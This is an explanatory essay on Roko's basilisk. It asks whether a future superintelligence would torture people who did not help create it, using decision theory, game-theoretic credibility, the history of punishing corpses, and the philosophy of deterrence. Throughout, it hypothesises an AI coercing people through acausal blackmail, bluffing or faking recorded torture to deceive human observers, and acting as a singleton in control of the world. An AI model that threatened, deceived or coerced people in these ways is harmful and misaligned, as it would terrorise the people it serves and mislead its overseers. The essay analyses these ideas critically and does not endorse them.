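# Would a superintelligence have any reason to torture people who can no longer affect the world?

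## Roko's basilisk and what counts as a reason to punish

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the name fits because hearing the argument supposedly exposes the hearer to the punishment.

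The most common reply to Roko's basilisk is that the machine would have no reason to punish anyone, because by the time it exists, people have already helped or failed to help, and hurting them can't change that. Whether this is right depends on what "a reason to punish" means, and people use the phrase in several different ways.

### What Roko argued

Roko was attacking Yudkowsky's proposal that a safe superintelligence should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The AI in Roko's story is therefore the benevolent one its designers hoped for, and his argument depends on that benevolence.

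A benevolent superintelligence could prevent a great many deaths, so by its own values it should come into existence as early as possible, and humanity should run as little risk as possible of destroying itself first. Money helps with both. In 2010 a small number of people knew about existential risks (threats to the survival of humanity as a whole) and gave money to reduce them. They might have given more if they had expected to suffer for holding back. Roko therefore raised the possibility, in a passage preserved on the LessWrong wiki, that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew of the risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act one may later not want to perform.

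The punishment would fall only on people who had heard of the AI, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. Roko thought the most likely targets were people who had considered this argument, since they had the best chance of predicting what the AI would do. He noticed the perverse result that people could be better off for having ignored the problem. In a passage quoted in RationalWiki's hostile article *Roko's basilisk*, those people get a world of "fun and plenty", while a large share of the donors, "say, the least generous half", get a living hell. Roko granted that this would be unjust, calling it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that does the most good in total.

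The AI sends no message to people in 2010 and cannot physically affect them. Any force the threat has comes from those people correctly predicting what the AI will do. A threat that works only through the victim's prediction in this way is usually called acausal blackmail.

Many later accounts present Roko as a man trying to frighten people into donating. He drew the opposite conclusion, as Rob Bensinger pointed out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). If an AI with these goals would torture the people who tried hardest to help, nobody should build an AI with these goals. When another user objected that such threats would sooner raise a mob against Yudkowsky's institute than raise money for it, Roko answered: "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the institute to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that ruled out threats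 against donors. (He also had an escape route for worried donors, according to the RationalWiki article. They should buy a lottery ticket and firmly commit the winnings to AI research, on the theory that the universe keeps branching and that in some branch they win.)

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within hours and banned the topic for several years, although he thought the argument failed and other users mostly rejected it too. The ban made the idea far more famous than the post had.

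### People who can no longer affect the world

The dead are the larger of two groups of people who can no longer affect the world. If a superintelligence arrives a century from now, nearly everyone who read Roko's post will already have died. The AI could punish them only as copies, meaning minds it has simulated or rebuilt to match theirs. Making a copy might require far more information about the person than survives, and philosophers disagree about whether the copy would be that person.

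The other group is people who declined to donate and are still alive. If the AI has become a singleton, a single agent with no rival able to oppose it, and has complete control, these people can't hinder it. They can't speed up its arrival either, because it has already arrived.

It matters that the victims can no longer affect the world, because ordinary punishment serves several purposes. A prison sentence keeps a dangerous man off the streets, may reform him, and warns everyone who reads about the trial. An AI that still had rivals might hurt its opponents for the same reasons. Once an AI has secure control of the world, however, it has no danger to contain, from the living or the dead, and nobody whose conduct it needs to influence. The remaining question is whether it would have any other reason to hurt people for something they did long ago.

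### Four things that "a reason" can mean

An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it helps bring about something else the agent wants. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, people usually take painkillers for an instrumental reason, and being free of pain is the final goal.

A shopkeeper might prosecute a shoplifter, even though the case costs him more than the goods were worth, because other thieves will hear about it and go elsewhere. This is deterrence, or influencing conduct by the prospect of punishment. His reason is instrumental because it depends on the effects of the prosecution itself. If he learned that no thief would ever hear of the case and that the shoplifter was about to emigrate, he would no longer have such a reason.

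A teacher in her last year before retirement announces in September that late essays will get no marks. Her pupils hand in their work on time all year, until the last essay of her career arrives a day late. Failing it will do nothing for her, since she has no more classes to keep in order. But her pupils were punctual because they expected her to apply the rule to every essay, including the last. If they had expected her to drop the rule once it stopped being useful, more of those last essays would have been late. A policy, unlike a single act, is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. The teacher's policy benefited her, even though applying it to the last essay would not. People who think carefully about rational choice disagree about whether this gives her a reason to fail the essay, and much of the dispute over the basilisk is the same disagreement with higher stakes.

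Neither kind of usefulness matters to a widow who wants the drunk driver who killed her husband to go to prison. The crash left the driver paralysed, so he will never drive again. She would want the sentence even if no other driver ever heard of it, and even if nobody could have foreseen it, because she thinks he deserves it. Punishment for that reason, whatever its effects, is retribution, and for the widow it is a final goal. It makes no sense to tell her that the punishment comes too late to bring her husband back, because she knows that and never wanted it for that purpose.

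Finally, "reason" can mean just a cause, in the way that frost is the reason a pipe burst. A man alone in his car might shout at someone who cut in front of him two minutes ago and has since turned off the road. His anger causes the shouting, but he doesn't expect the shouting to achieve anything, and he has no policy of shouting that he hopes to benefit from.

Real punishers usually mix these motives. A judge may pass one sentence partly to deter and partly because the defendant deserves it, and may be angry as well. We can still distinguish the motives by checking whether the wish to punish survives when the circumstances change. If nobody else would know about the punishment, the widow would still want it, but the shopkeeper would lose interest.

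None of the four reasons has to be morally good. The basilisk depends on what could lead a superintelligence to punish people, and Roko himself thought the punishment would be unjust.

The reply that torture would come too late completely defeats the shopkeeper's reason for punishing, but not the widow's or the angry driver's. Whether it defeats the teacher's depends on what one thinks a rational agent is choosing when it makes a decision. There is a standard test case for that question.

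### Choosing against an exact copy of oneself

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can see the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a version in which the other player is a perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms with no way to communicate, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The payoffs are these:

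| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | Each gets $1,000,000 | The player gets nothing, the twin $1,001,000 |
| **The player defects** | The player gets $1,001,000, the twin nothing | Each gets $1,000 |

The dollars stand for everything that a player cares about, so sympathy for the twin cannot tip the balance.

Causal decision theory holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) reduces it to a slogan: "Choose the action with the best causal effect." Nothing that the player does in one room has any effect on the other room, so the theory treats the twin's choice as a fixed unknown. Call the probability that the twin cooperates *p*. Then the two options are worth:

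- cooperate: 1,000,000 × *p*
- defect: 1,001,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*), which comes to 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000

Defecting pays exactly $1,000 more than cooperating whatever *p* is, so the player defects. The twin does the same calculation and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this calculation is wrong because it includes a case in which one player cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen with two exact copies. Under their functional decision theory, the player asks what would follow if this same reasoning ended in each answer. If it ends in "cooperate", both copies cooperate and the player gets $1,000,000. If it ends in "defect", both defect and the player gets $1,000, so the player chooses to cooperate.

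Functional decision theory is one of the logical decision theories, in which an agent also considers how others' accurate predictions of it depend on its decision. The family also includes Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which Roko was using, and updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed. In the best-known form of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act.

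Many defenders of causal decision theory, the academic standard, accept its result in the twin case. They hold that defecting against a perfect copy is rational because, whatever the copy does, the defector ends up better off than he would have by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, report this view and reject it, but they also show that the answer depends on when someone asks the question. Suppose that a programmer can rewrite one of the two players after the copying and before the game. Rewriting that player to defect is plainly right, since the other player's code will stay as it is. But if the programmer is writing the original code, which will go into both players, the code should make them cooperate. The retiring teacher faces something similar. In September she benefits a good deal from being the sort of teacher who will fail the last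 late essay, but by June she gains nothing by failing it.

Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an inexact copy, such as an opponent who will make the same choice 90% of the time. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating against such an opponent is worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. Cooperating has the higher average payoff whenever the chance of a match is above 50.05%. But a logical decision theory supports cooperating only if the choices match because the two players' reasoning is connected, and not if the opponent decides in some unrelated way. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), for example, the functional decision theorist defects against a causal one.

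Roko put the two players at different times. The LessWrong wiki explains this with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob, who does not exist yet. Bob is a program that will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows his source code exactly and is certain that he will one day run. To predict what he will do, she in effect runs a copy of him in her head, so his decision and her prediction are connected as the twins' decisions are. If Bob follows a logical decision theory, he can treat his choice as bearing on her prediction, and he seems to have a reason to carry out the threat. If he follows causal decision theory, he treats Alice's choice as already settled and does not punish her for it. Alice knows this from reading his code, so she keeps her money.

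## The view that nothing is gained once the past is settled

Anyone who accepts causal decision theory can turn the reply that torture comes too late into an exact argument. Take a woman called Ann, who heard about the AI, could have given money to help create it, and bought a new kitchen instead. The AI now exists and is deciding whether to torture her, or a copy of her if she has died. The case against doing so has six steps:

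1. The AI does not want Ann to suffer for its own sake. It would torture her only if that brought about something else it wants.
2. An act can affect only what happens after it.
3. Ann decided what to do with her money before the AI existed. Nothing the AI does now can affect her decision, or whether and when the AI came into existence.
4. Nobody else will act differently, in any way the AI cares about, because it tortured Ann.
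5. The torture uses computing power and energy that the AI could spend on something it wants.
6. So the torture has a cost and no benefit, and an agent that chooses the act with the best expected effects will not carry it out.

Few people would dispute that an act can't change the past. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject another part of the argument. They might suppose that the AI wants Ann's suffering for its own sake, or that an agent should choose whole policies instead of weighing each act by its effects. The claim that nobody else will act differently depends on the AI's circumstances, so it could be true of one AI and false of another.

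Commenters on LessWrong raised this objection to Roko's post in 2010, and Yudkowsky restated it on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk is that a future agent carrying out the threat "just expends resources at no gain to itself". He added that causal decision theory makes the point precise, because torture in the future cannot physically cause anything better in the past. But he noted that most arguments against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, including his own, are also arguments against this objection, so he did not rely on it alone to reject the basilisk.

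### The sum for one person

Suppose the AI values its existence at 1,000 units. Ann's gift would have raised the chance that it would exist by one in a million, so in advance the gift was worth 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 units. The AI would lose 0.0001 units by torturing a copy of Ann, a tenth of what the gift was worth.

By the time the AI can torture Ann, doing so can no longer get it the gift. Ann kept her money, the AI came to exist anyway, and it already has its 1,000 units. It still has 1,000 if it leaves her alone, and 999.9999 if it tortures her. The gift was worth 0.001, more than the 0.0001 the AI would lose by torturing her, but that doesn't justify the torture because the AI won't receive the gift either way.

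Torturing Ann would reduce the AI's total by the same amount however much she could have helped. If she had been a billionaire whose money would have raised the AI's chances by one in ten, her gift would have been worth 100 units, but torturing her would still take the AI from 1,000 units to 999.9999.

A superintelligence that gains nothing from torturing Ann has no reason to do it, even if it would never notice losing 0.0001 units. A billionaire could burn a ten-dollar note every morning without feeling any poorer, but he doesn't, because he gains nothing by it. Even if the AI lost nothing by torturing Ann, it would only be indifferent between torturing her and leaving her alone. It would be just as indifferent about torturing the most generous donor or working out another digit of pi, so nobody would have grounds to expect one of these rather than another. Small losses also add up, and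 torturing a million people in Ann's position would lose the AI 100 units, a tenth of what its whole existence is worth to it.

If torturing Ann takes almost no resources, almost any benefit would justify it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining a single unit is worth 0.001 units, ten times the 0.0001 units the torture would use. So the causal argument works only if the expected benefit is zero or very close to it, because the torture uses too little to be ruled out on those grounds alone.

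The figure of 0.0001 is far too low for the AI that Roko described, because that AI is benevolent and so wants to avoid Ann's pain. Yudkowsky found it obvious that no AI pursuing humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would torture people for having heard of Roko's idea. He also denied that anyone could call an AI that did so friendly or utilitarian, since torture and blackmail go against common human values. The low figure suits an AI that is indifferent to Ann, and even that AI loses by torturing her.

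### Threats that are not credible

A father driving to the seaside tells his children that he will turn the car round if they don't stop fighting. He has paid for the hotel and wants the holiday as much as they do. This is the last holiday the family will take together, so he has no future trips to think about. The children go on fighting because they know that he would lose the holiday and gain nothing by turning round.

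Game theorists call a threat credible only if the person making it would be better off carrying it out when the time came. They test this by working backwards from the last decision. If the children ignored the father, he would drive on. The children can foresee this, so his threat gives them no reason to stop.

In the basilisk, the AI decides last. It does better by leaving Ann alone, whatever she did with her money. Ann can work this out in advance, so she buys the kitchen. If the reasoning is right, the AI has no reason to torture her, so she has no reason to fear it.

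People who make threats often try to get round this by arranging to lose something if they back down. A union leader might promise her members that she will resign if she calls off a strike without winning a pay rise. She then has something to gain by going through with the strike, so the employer takes her more seriously. But the promise works only if she makes it before the employer decides.

The precommitment that Roko imagined would come too late to influence Ann's choice. An AI cannot bind itself before it exists, and even if it did so on its first day, Ann would have chosen long before. Binding itself to a useless punishment would then be as pointless as carrying it out. Causal decision theorists also deny that the AI might be an agent that sticks to useful policies without binding itself.

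### The same argument about hell

Christians who believe in hell have faced a version of this problem for centuries. On the traditional view, hell continues after the Last Judgment, when nobody can sin or repent anymore, so the punishment cannot reform the damned or warn anyone else.

In *Of the Immortality of the Soul*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume used this view to argue against belief in an afterlife. Some people believed there must be an afterlife because a just God would punish the wicked. Hume replied that punishment without a purpose does not fit human ideas of goodness and justice, and that "no end can be served by it after the whole scene is closed". He thought human courts supported this, because only thoughts of necessity and the public interest harden judges and juries enough to punish people who have done them no personal injury.

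Hume made a moral claim, that pointless punishment is unjust, and a factual one, that punishment can achieve nothing once everyone's conduct is over. An AI might not care whether pointless punishment is just, so the basilisk argument depends on whether the factual claim is true. Hume assumed that giving people what they deserve is not itself a purpose. Immanuel Kant thought that a state should punish the guilty even when nobody benefits, and an AI that agreed with Kant would not be persuaded by Hume's argument.

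John Tillotson, a believer, had made a related point in defence of hell in the previous century. He was Dean of St Paul's, and later became Archbishop of Canterbury. In *A Sermon Preached before the Queen at Whitehall*, given in March 1690, he responded to the complaint that eternal torment is too much for sins that are soon over. He argued that a lawgiver doesn't have to match penalties to crimes, but sets them high enough to keep people from breaking the law, which may mean threatening something terrible.

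Tillotson then distinguished threats from promises. A promise gives another person a right to what was promised, so breaking it wrongs that person. Someone who makes a threat gives nobody such a right. He "keeps the right of punishing in his own hand", and has to carry out the threat only as far as good government requires. Tillotson's example was the city of Nineveh, which God threatened to destroy and then spared. Sparing it wronged nobody, though it infuriated Jonah, the prophet who had delivered the threat.

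Tillotson's distinction removes one reason the AI might have had to torture Ann. People sometimes carry out pointless threats because they feel bound by their word. The AI never gave Ann its word about anything, and if it had, she would be unlikely to object to being spared.

Tillotson also held that the main purpose of a threat is to prevent the punishment. God threatens people so that they will avoid sin and escape hell. If that is right, a threat has either worked or failed before anyone has to carry it out. Tillotson saw the danger in drawing this conclusion too openly, since a threat loses its force once people think nobody will carry it out. He therefore told his listeners to expect hell and called it impious to teach otherwise, even though the same sermon had just explained why God was free to let sinners off. The basilisk's threat has the same problem, because Ann can follow the causal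 argument, and if she accepts it, the threat will not frighten her.

### The advantage of bluffing

If people believe in a threat, the threatener can benefit from it without ever carrying it out. Yudkowsky made this point about the basilisk in 2014. A blackmailing AI, he wrote, would much rather have people believe in the blackmail than spend resources on following through. In Ann's case the gains and losses look like this, with zero standing for the AI's position if she gives nothing and it leaves her alone:

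| | Ann believes the threat and gives | Ann gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI would really torture her** | +0.001 | −0.0001 |
| **The AI is bluffing** | +0.001 | 0 |

If Ann gives, the AI has nobody to punish, so a bluff works as well as a real threat. If she gives nothing, the bluffing AI saves the resources it would have used to torture her. Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by defecting while the other cooperates in the belief that both will. For the AI, defecting means letting people expect the torture and then not carrying it out.

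All this depends on Ann being unable to tell a bluff from a real threat. If she could predict the AI so well that she gave money only when it would really torture her for refusing, the AI would gain nothing by bluffing. It is unclear how much she would have to know about the AI to do that, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth knew enough. She can't find out by waiting, because she can't observe what the AI does to people like her until her own chance to donate has passed. Tillotson made a similar point about hell, remarking that sinners will not learn for certain whether it is everlasting until they arrive, when it is too late to avoid it.

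### Punishing the dead to influence the living

So far only Ann's conduct has mattered. But the father in the car might turn round after all if he had ten more years of family holidays ahead, because the children would believe him next time. A commenter on the LessWrong page about the basilisk made this point in 2019, saying that an AI would hardly bother with retribution for things people did before it existed unless it was "seeking to establish credibility". Of the objections to the causal argument that a causal decision theorist can accept, this is the most serious, because it identifies something in the future that the torture might change.

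Governments have punished dead people for this kind of reason. Parliament's *An act for better preventing the horrid crime of murder*, which historians call the Murder Act, took effect in 1752. Its declared aim was to add "some further terror and peculiar mark of infamy" to the death penalty. After hanging a murderer, the authorities had to give the body to surgeons for dissection or hang it in chains, usually in an iron cage, called a gibbet, beside a public road. No murderer could be buried unless surgeons had dissected the body first. Judges had to announce this in open court straight after the verdict, to horrify the murderer and everyone else in the room.

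Murderers could not feel the dissection or gibbeting that the Murder Act of 1752 required after they were hanged. But pamphleteers had complained since the 1690s that hanging was too quick and gentle to frighten anybody, as the historian Peter King documents in *Punishing the Criminal Corpse, 1700–1840* (2017). Courts could already hang people for many lesser crimes, and the Act let them mark murder as worse. More than 1,000 offenders were dissected or gibbeted under it. Some gibbets stood for decades. Tom Otter killed his wife on their wedding day in 1805, and his gibbet stood in Lincolnshire until a storm brought it down in 1850.

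The law could influence people in two ways, one of which was through a living person's fear of what would happen to his body. *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of the archaeologist Sarah Tarlow's study of the gibbet, describes prisoners who heard the death sentence calmly but broke down on learning that they would not be buried. Lambert Reading, whose sentence in 1775 included hanging in chains, offered to inform on other criminals' plans if the court would drop that part, and the court agreed. Once the AI exists, however, Ann's fear has already had any effect it will have.

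The other way was through the people who saw the body or heard about it afterwards, and an AI might still use this one. English officials paid for this effect. A sheriff could profit from a dissection, because surgeons would pay for the body, but according to Tarlow he nearly always lost money on a gibbet. By her count, courts in England and Wales also ordered the gibbet for 78 people convicted of lesser crimes than murder in the eighty-odd years after the Act. Of these, 64 had robbed the mail or highway travellers, or committed crimes at sea. Most gibbets stood near the scene of the crime, so anyone thinking of robbing travellers on the same road would pass the body of a man who had done so.

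It is doubtful that any of this worked. Tarlow calls the deterrent effect "unproven". She found newspaper reports of 21 highway robberies close to gibbets, and in 1818 Hannah Bocking murdered Jane Grant while the two were visiting one. In 1772 the Recorder of London, a senior judge, counted 80 murder convictions in London and Middlesex in the twenty years before the Act and 75 in the twenty years after it. London had grown quickly, so murder had become rarer relative to the population, but that could have had many causes. In *The Murder Act* (2023), the historian Simon Devereaux thinks public dissections were so uncommon that they probably inspired "fascination rather than deterrent horror".

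Parliament had other motives. Tarlow reads the phrase about infamy as a sign of retribution, and Devereaux points out that the Act gave surgeons a legal supply of bodies to learn from, at a time when operations had to be fast because there was no anaesthetic. Even so, the Act is a fair example of people punishing the dead because they expected the living to take notice. A superintelligence would presumably forecast the effects of such a display better than Parliament did, and it would stage one only where it expected a real effect.

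A more famous case, the trial of Pope Formosus, had even less to do with the dead man. Formosus died in the spring of 896, and the following January Pope Stephen VI had his body dug up, dressed in papal robes and put on trial in Rome. A deacon had to answer for him. The court found Formosus guilty and annulled his acts as pope, so the clergy he had ordained lost their standing. Historians usually explain the trial by the struggle over who should be emperor, in which Formosus had taken sides. It failed as a show of strength, since Stephen's opponents imprisoned him within months and strangled him in prison. The trial achieved something for a while only through its ruling on ordinations, which the court could have made without the body.

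### When an AI would have an audience

An AI would have Parliament's kind of reason for torturing Ann only if four conditions held. Someone else must exist when the AI decides. They must still be able to do something the AI cares about. They must learn of the torture and take it as a warning about their own conduct. And faking the torture must work less well than carrying it out.

The crowd around a gibbet met the first three conditions because the people in it were alive, might one day be tempted to murder someone, and could see the body. Unlike that crowd, the AI's audience could not commit the offence being punished, because people can fail to help create this particular AI only before it exists. Torturing Ann would therefore deter nobody from doing what she did. At most it could teach a more general lesson, such as that the AI hurts those who let it down even when doing so is wasteful.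 The AI could teach that lesson better by punishing someone who was defying it at the time, which would also stop the defiance.

The condition about fakes is even harder to meet. English surgeons were largely free to decide how much to cut. When they had to dissect an aristocrat, Earl Ferrers, in 1760, newspapers reported that some thought a scratch would be enough. They settled on a limited operation and then let the public in to look. A superintelligence could fake the whole punishment. It could release a recording of Ann's copy in agony without ever making a copy that could feel anything, and no human viewer could tell. So a human audience gives the AI a reason to fake the torture but hardly any reason to carry it out. Only an observer that could inspect the AI's computations would catch the deception, and it would probably have to be another AI of similar ability.

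A rival superintelligence is therefore the most plausible audience. Suppose, in the same illustrative units, that torturing Ann has one chance in a thousand of making a rival back down in a dispute worth 10 units. The expected gain is 0.01 units, a hundred times the 0.0001 units the torture uses up. But the rival might also react badly. If the torture is equally likely to provoke a fight in which the AI loses 10 units, the expected gain and loss cancel out, leaving the AI 0.0001 units worse off than if it had not tortured her.

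A bad reaction may well be more likely. In a separate discussion of threats, Yudkowsky argued that sane agents should strongly oppose "utility function inverters", agents that pressure others by threatening to bring about whatever their victims most want to avoid. He thought that nobody should want to live in a world where such tactics are a normal part of bargaining. If an AI tortured Ann in front of rivals who agreed with Yudkowsky, it would give them a reason to unite against it.

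The AI would have less reason to set an example for its own successors. If it designs its replacement, it can give the replacement the goals it wants and does not need to frighten it. If humans were going to build the next AI and the present one wanted them to hurry, an example might influence them, since they could still decline to help, as Ann did. But because they are human, the AI could deceive them with a fake example.

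### What is left for a singleton

Even an agent that fights for its reputation loses that reason as its audience runs out. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in twenty towns, where each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. Whenever one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which costs it more than sharing. A price war in the first town looks worthwhile because nineteen other competitors are watching.

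In the twentieth town, however, there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the nineteenth town can't frighten the last competitor, and the chain has no reason to start one there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Selten himself doubted that a sensible manager would act this way. Other economists later showed that the chain can profit from early price wars if its competitors suspect it might simply enjoy them. Even then, a chain that cares only about money shares the market in the last town.

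A singleton is like the chain after the twentieth town. An AI might conceivably have gained something by making an example of Ann while it was seeking power and still had rivals. Once it has secure control, it gains nothing at home from a reputation for punishment, because nobody within its reach can oppose it.

A singleton that controls the Earth, or even the whole galaxy, could still one day meet a civilisation from somewhere else, and it might want to have a frightening reputation when it does. Torturing Ann would help only if the two met, the other civilisation learned about Ann, it could tell that the torture was real, and it gave way as a result. If each of these has a one in ten chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is one in 10,000. The torture would then be worthwhile for the AI only if it valued getting its way at more than 1 unit.

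That is not an absurd amount for an AI that values its existence at 1,000. But the AI would also have to account for the chance that news of Ann's torture would turn a possible trading partner into an enemy, and it would surely have better ways to impress a stranger than torturing her. A civilisation too far away to ever receive a signal can't be an audience, because nothing the AI does to Ann can affect it.

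## The view that a policy of punishing can pay even when the act does not

A singleton gains nothing by torturing Ann, and people who think it might do so anyway can accept this. They claim that the AI gains from being the kind of agent that tortures people who refuse to help, because people who foresee this will help more. Its reason would then resemble that of the retiring teacher, who fails the last late essay because her rule got earlier essays handed in on time. Philosophers had argued about such reasons for decades before Roko's post, mostly because of nuclear weapons.

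### Intending to retaliate

Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a country whose only reliable protection against a nuclear attack is the threat to strike back. The threat will very probably work if the country intends to carry it out. Bluffing is too risky, because the enemy would probably find out through leaks or spies. But if the enemy attacked anyway, striking back would kill many millions of innocent people, and the extra fallout might wipe out the human race. The country knows that it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

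Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but the intention to retaliate has what he called "autonomous effects", because it influences the enemy whether or not anyone fires a missile. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, retaliation would add 100 more, and a sincere threat cuts the chance of an attack from 20% to 2%. The threat reduces the expected harm from 20 units to 4, even though carrying it out would only double the damage.

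A rational and decent leader would therefore want to intend to retaliate, but Kavka thought she could not form that intention. She could promise herself to retaliate, but that would only be trying to form it. To intend an act rationally, a person must be moved by reasons for the act, and all of the leader's reasons are for having the intention. She would have to make herself less rational or less good before she could protect her country this way.

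In 1983 Kavka restated the problem as a puzzle about a toxin, with no moral question involved. A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin will make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money will reach his account before he is due to drink, and he can keep it whether he drinks or not. Kavka thought that a rational man could not earn the money, because he would know at midnight that he would have no reason to drink the next day.

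An AI deciding what to do about Ann is in the same position as that man the next day. The policy of punishing has already worked or failed.

### Gauthier's case for carrying out the threat

The philosopher David Gauthier thought the man should drink the toxin. In a 1984 paper on deterrence, he argued that if the expected effects of adopting a threatening intention make it rational to adopt, it is also rational to carry it out. An agent that judges every act separately by its effects cannot make sincere threats or promises of this kind, so it does worse by its own standards than an agent that sticks to its plans. Gauthier saw no reason to call the less successful way of deciding rational.

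Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended drinking the toxin with a variant of the story in which the donor accepts a mechanical guarantee. The man lies on a couch all night, bound hand and foot, with a tube in his mouth, and at eight in the morning a time lock releases the toxin. Most people would agree that a million dollars is worth a miserable night and a day's illness. If so, it is better still to make up one's mind to drink the toxin and spend the night in bed. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

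By the same reasoning, if torturing people who refuse is the best policy the AI could have, then torturing Ann is rational, even though the torture itself achieves nothing.

### A rational intention to do something irrational

David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with most of Gauthier's work on deterrence but thought it could be rational to form an intention to retaliate and irrational to carry it out. Gauthier called this inconsistent. Lewis replied that the two judgements concern different acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." He admitted that the rational act might, sadly, cause the irrational one.

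Lewis also considered a better argument for Gauthier's side. To give himself an intention, a person has to give himself a desire that will later move him to act. Carrying out the intention would satisfy that desire, so perhaps it would be rational. Lewis answered that it would satisfy the implanted desire but do nothing for anything else the person wants.

Derek Parfit attacked Gauthier with examples in which a useful disposition turns out badly. In Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), two men live on a desert island and can read each other's characters. One tries to make the other his slave by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other sensibly makes himself someone who ignores threats, which should make threatening him pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's original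 view, it is rational for the second man to keep the coconut and die.

In another of Parfit's examples, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realizes that threats have become useless. Taking the drug is rational. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them does nothing to convince the robber, who already knows what the drug does. But it comes from a disposition that benefits the man, so Gauthier's view implies that it is rational, which Parfit found hard to believe.

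If Lewis and Parfit are right, a superintelligence could benefit from being disposed to torture people like Ann and still have no reason to torture her. An AI with that disposition would torture her whether or not it was rational to do so. But in these examples people acquire the disposition before it has to influence anyone. The man takes the drug while the robber is still deciding what to do, whereas Ann has decided before the AI exists.

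### Promises that worked and threats that failed

By 1994 Gauthier had given up most of his defence of threats, but he still defended promises. He compared two stories about farmers. In one, a farmer gets help with his harvest by assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. The farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by helping when his turn comes. But because his own harvest is already in, he will be better off even after a day's work in his neighbour's field than if he had never given the assurance.

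In the other story, two farmers maintain a lane together. One wants to stop doing his share, and the other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. The neighbour stops anyway. If the farmer who made the threat carries it out, he loses the use of the lane and ends up worse off than if he had made no threat and maintained it alone. Gauthier concluded that he should not carry out the threat, although the farmer with the harvest should keep his word.

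Unlike a promise, which usually has to be kept because it worked, a threat has to be carried out because it failed. The AI would torture Ann only if the prospect of torture had failed to influence her. Under Gauthier's later test, it should leave her alone, and the farmer should keep mending the lane.

Gauthier allowed an exception for general policies. A firm may lose money each time it retaliates against a competitor that cuts prices, and still be better off than if it had no policy of retaliating. This exception could matter for the AI because it would threaten other people besides Ann. Suppose there are a million people like her, and the policy raises the number who give from 100,000 to 200,000. The extra gifts, at 0.001 units each, are worth 100 units to the AI in advance. Torturing the 800,000 who still refuse would reduce that gain by 80 units. The policy as a whole would still leave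 the AI better off, so on this version of Gauthier's view it could be rational to torture Ann even though the threat failed in her case.

Duncan MacIntosh's *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality, and the Practical Duties of Agents* describes an objection to both of Gauthier's theories, which he calls the reversion problem. The agent is supposed to keep a commitment because having it benefits the agent. But once the other people have chosen, the commitment can no longer influence them, and the agent does better to drop it. They can foresee this, so the commitment never influences them at all. Most agents reach this point partway through their dealings with someone, but Ann has already chosen before the AI first runs.

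### How an updateless agent would decide

Updateless decision theory deals with reversion by having the agent evaluate its policies as though it had not yet learned how things turned out. In simplified form, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It lists the situations in which it might find itself.
2. It lists the possible policies, each of which assigns an act to every one of those situations.
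3. For each policy, it works out what would happen if its own decision procedure selected that policy. This includes what anyone who predicts the agent accurately would have predicted.
4. It selects the policy with the best expected result, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything.
5. It looks at which situation it is actually in, and does what the policy prescribes.

Bob, the future program whose code Alice can read, could face two situations, one in which Alice left him money and one in which she did not. In each he can harm her or leave her alone, which gives him four policies. Suppose he gains 10 units from the money and loses 1 by harming Alice, and Alice will pay only if that saves her from harm.

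| Bob's policy | What Alice does after reading it | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| Never harm her | Keeps the money | 0 |
| Harm her only if she left nothing | Leaves the money | +10 |
| Harm her only if she left money | Keeps the money | 0 |
| Harm her in either case | Keeps the money | −1 |

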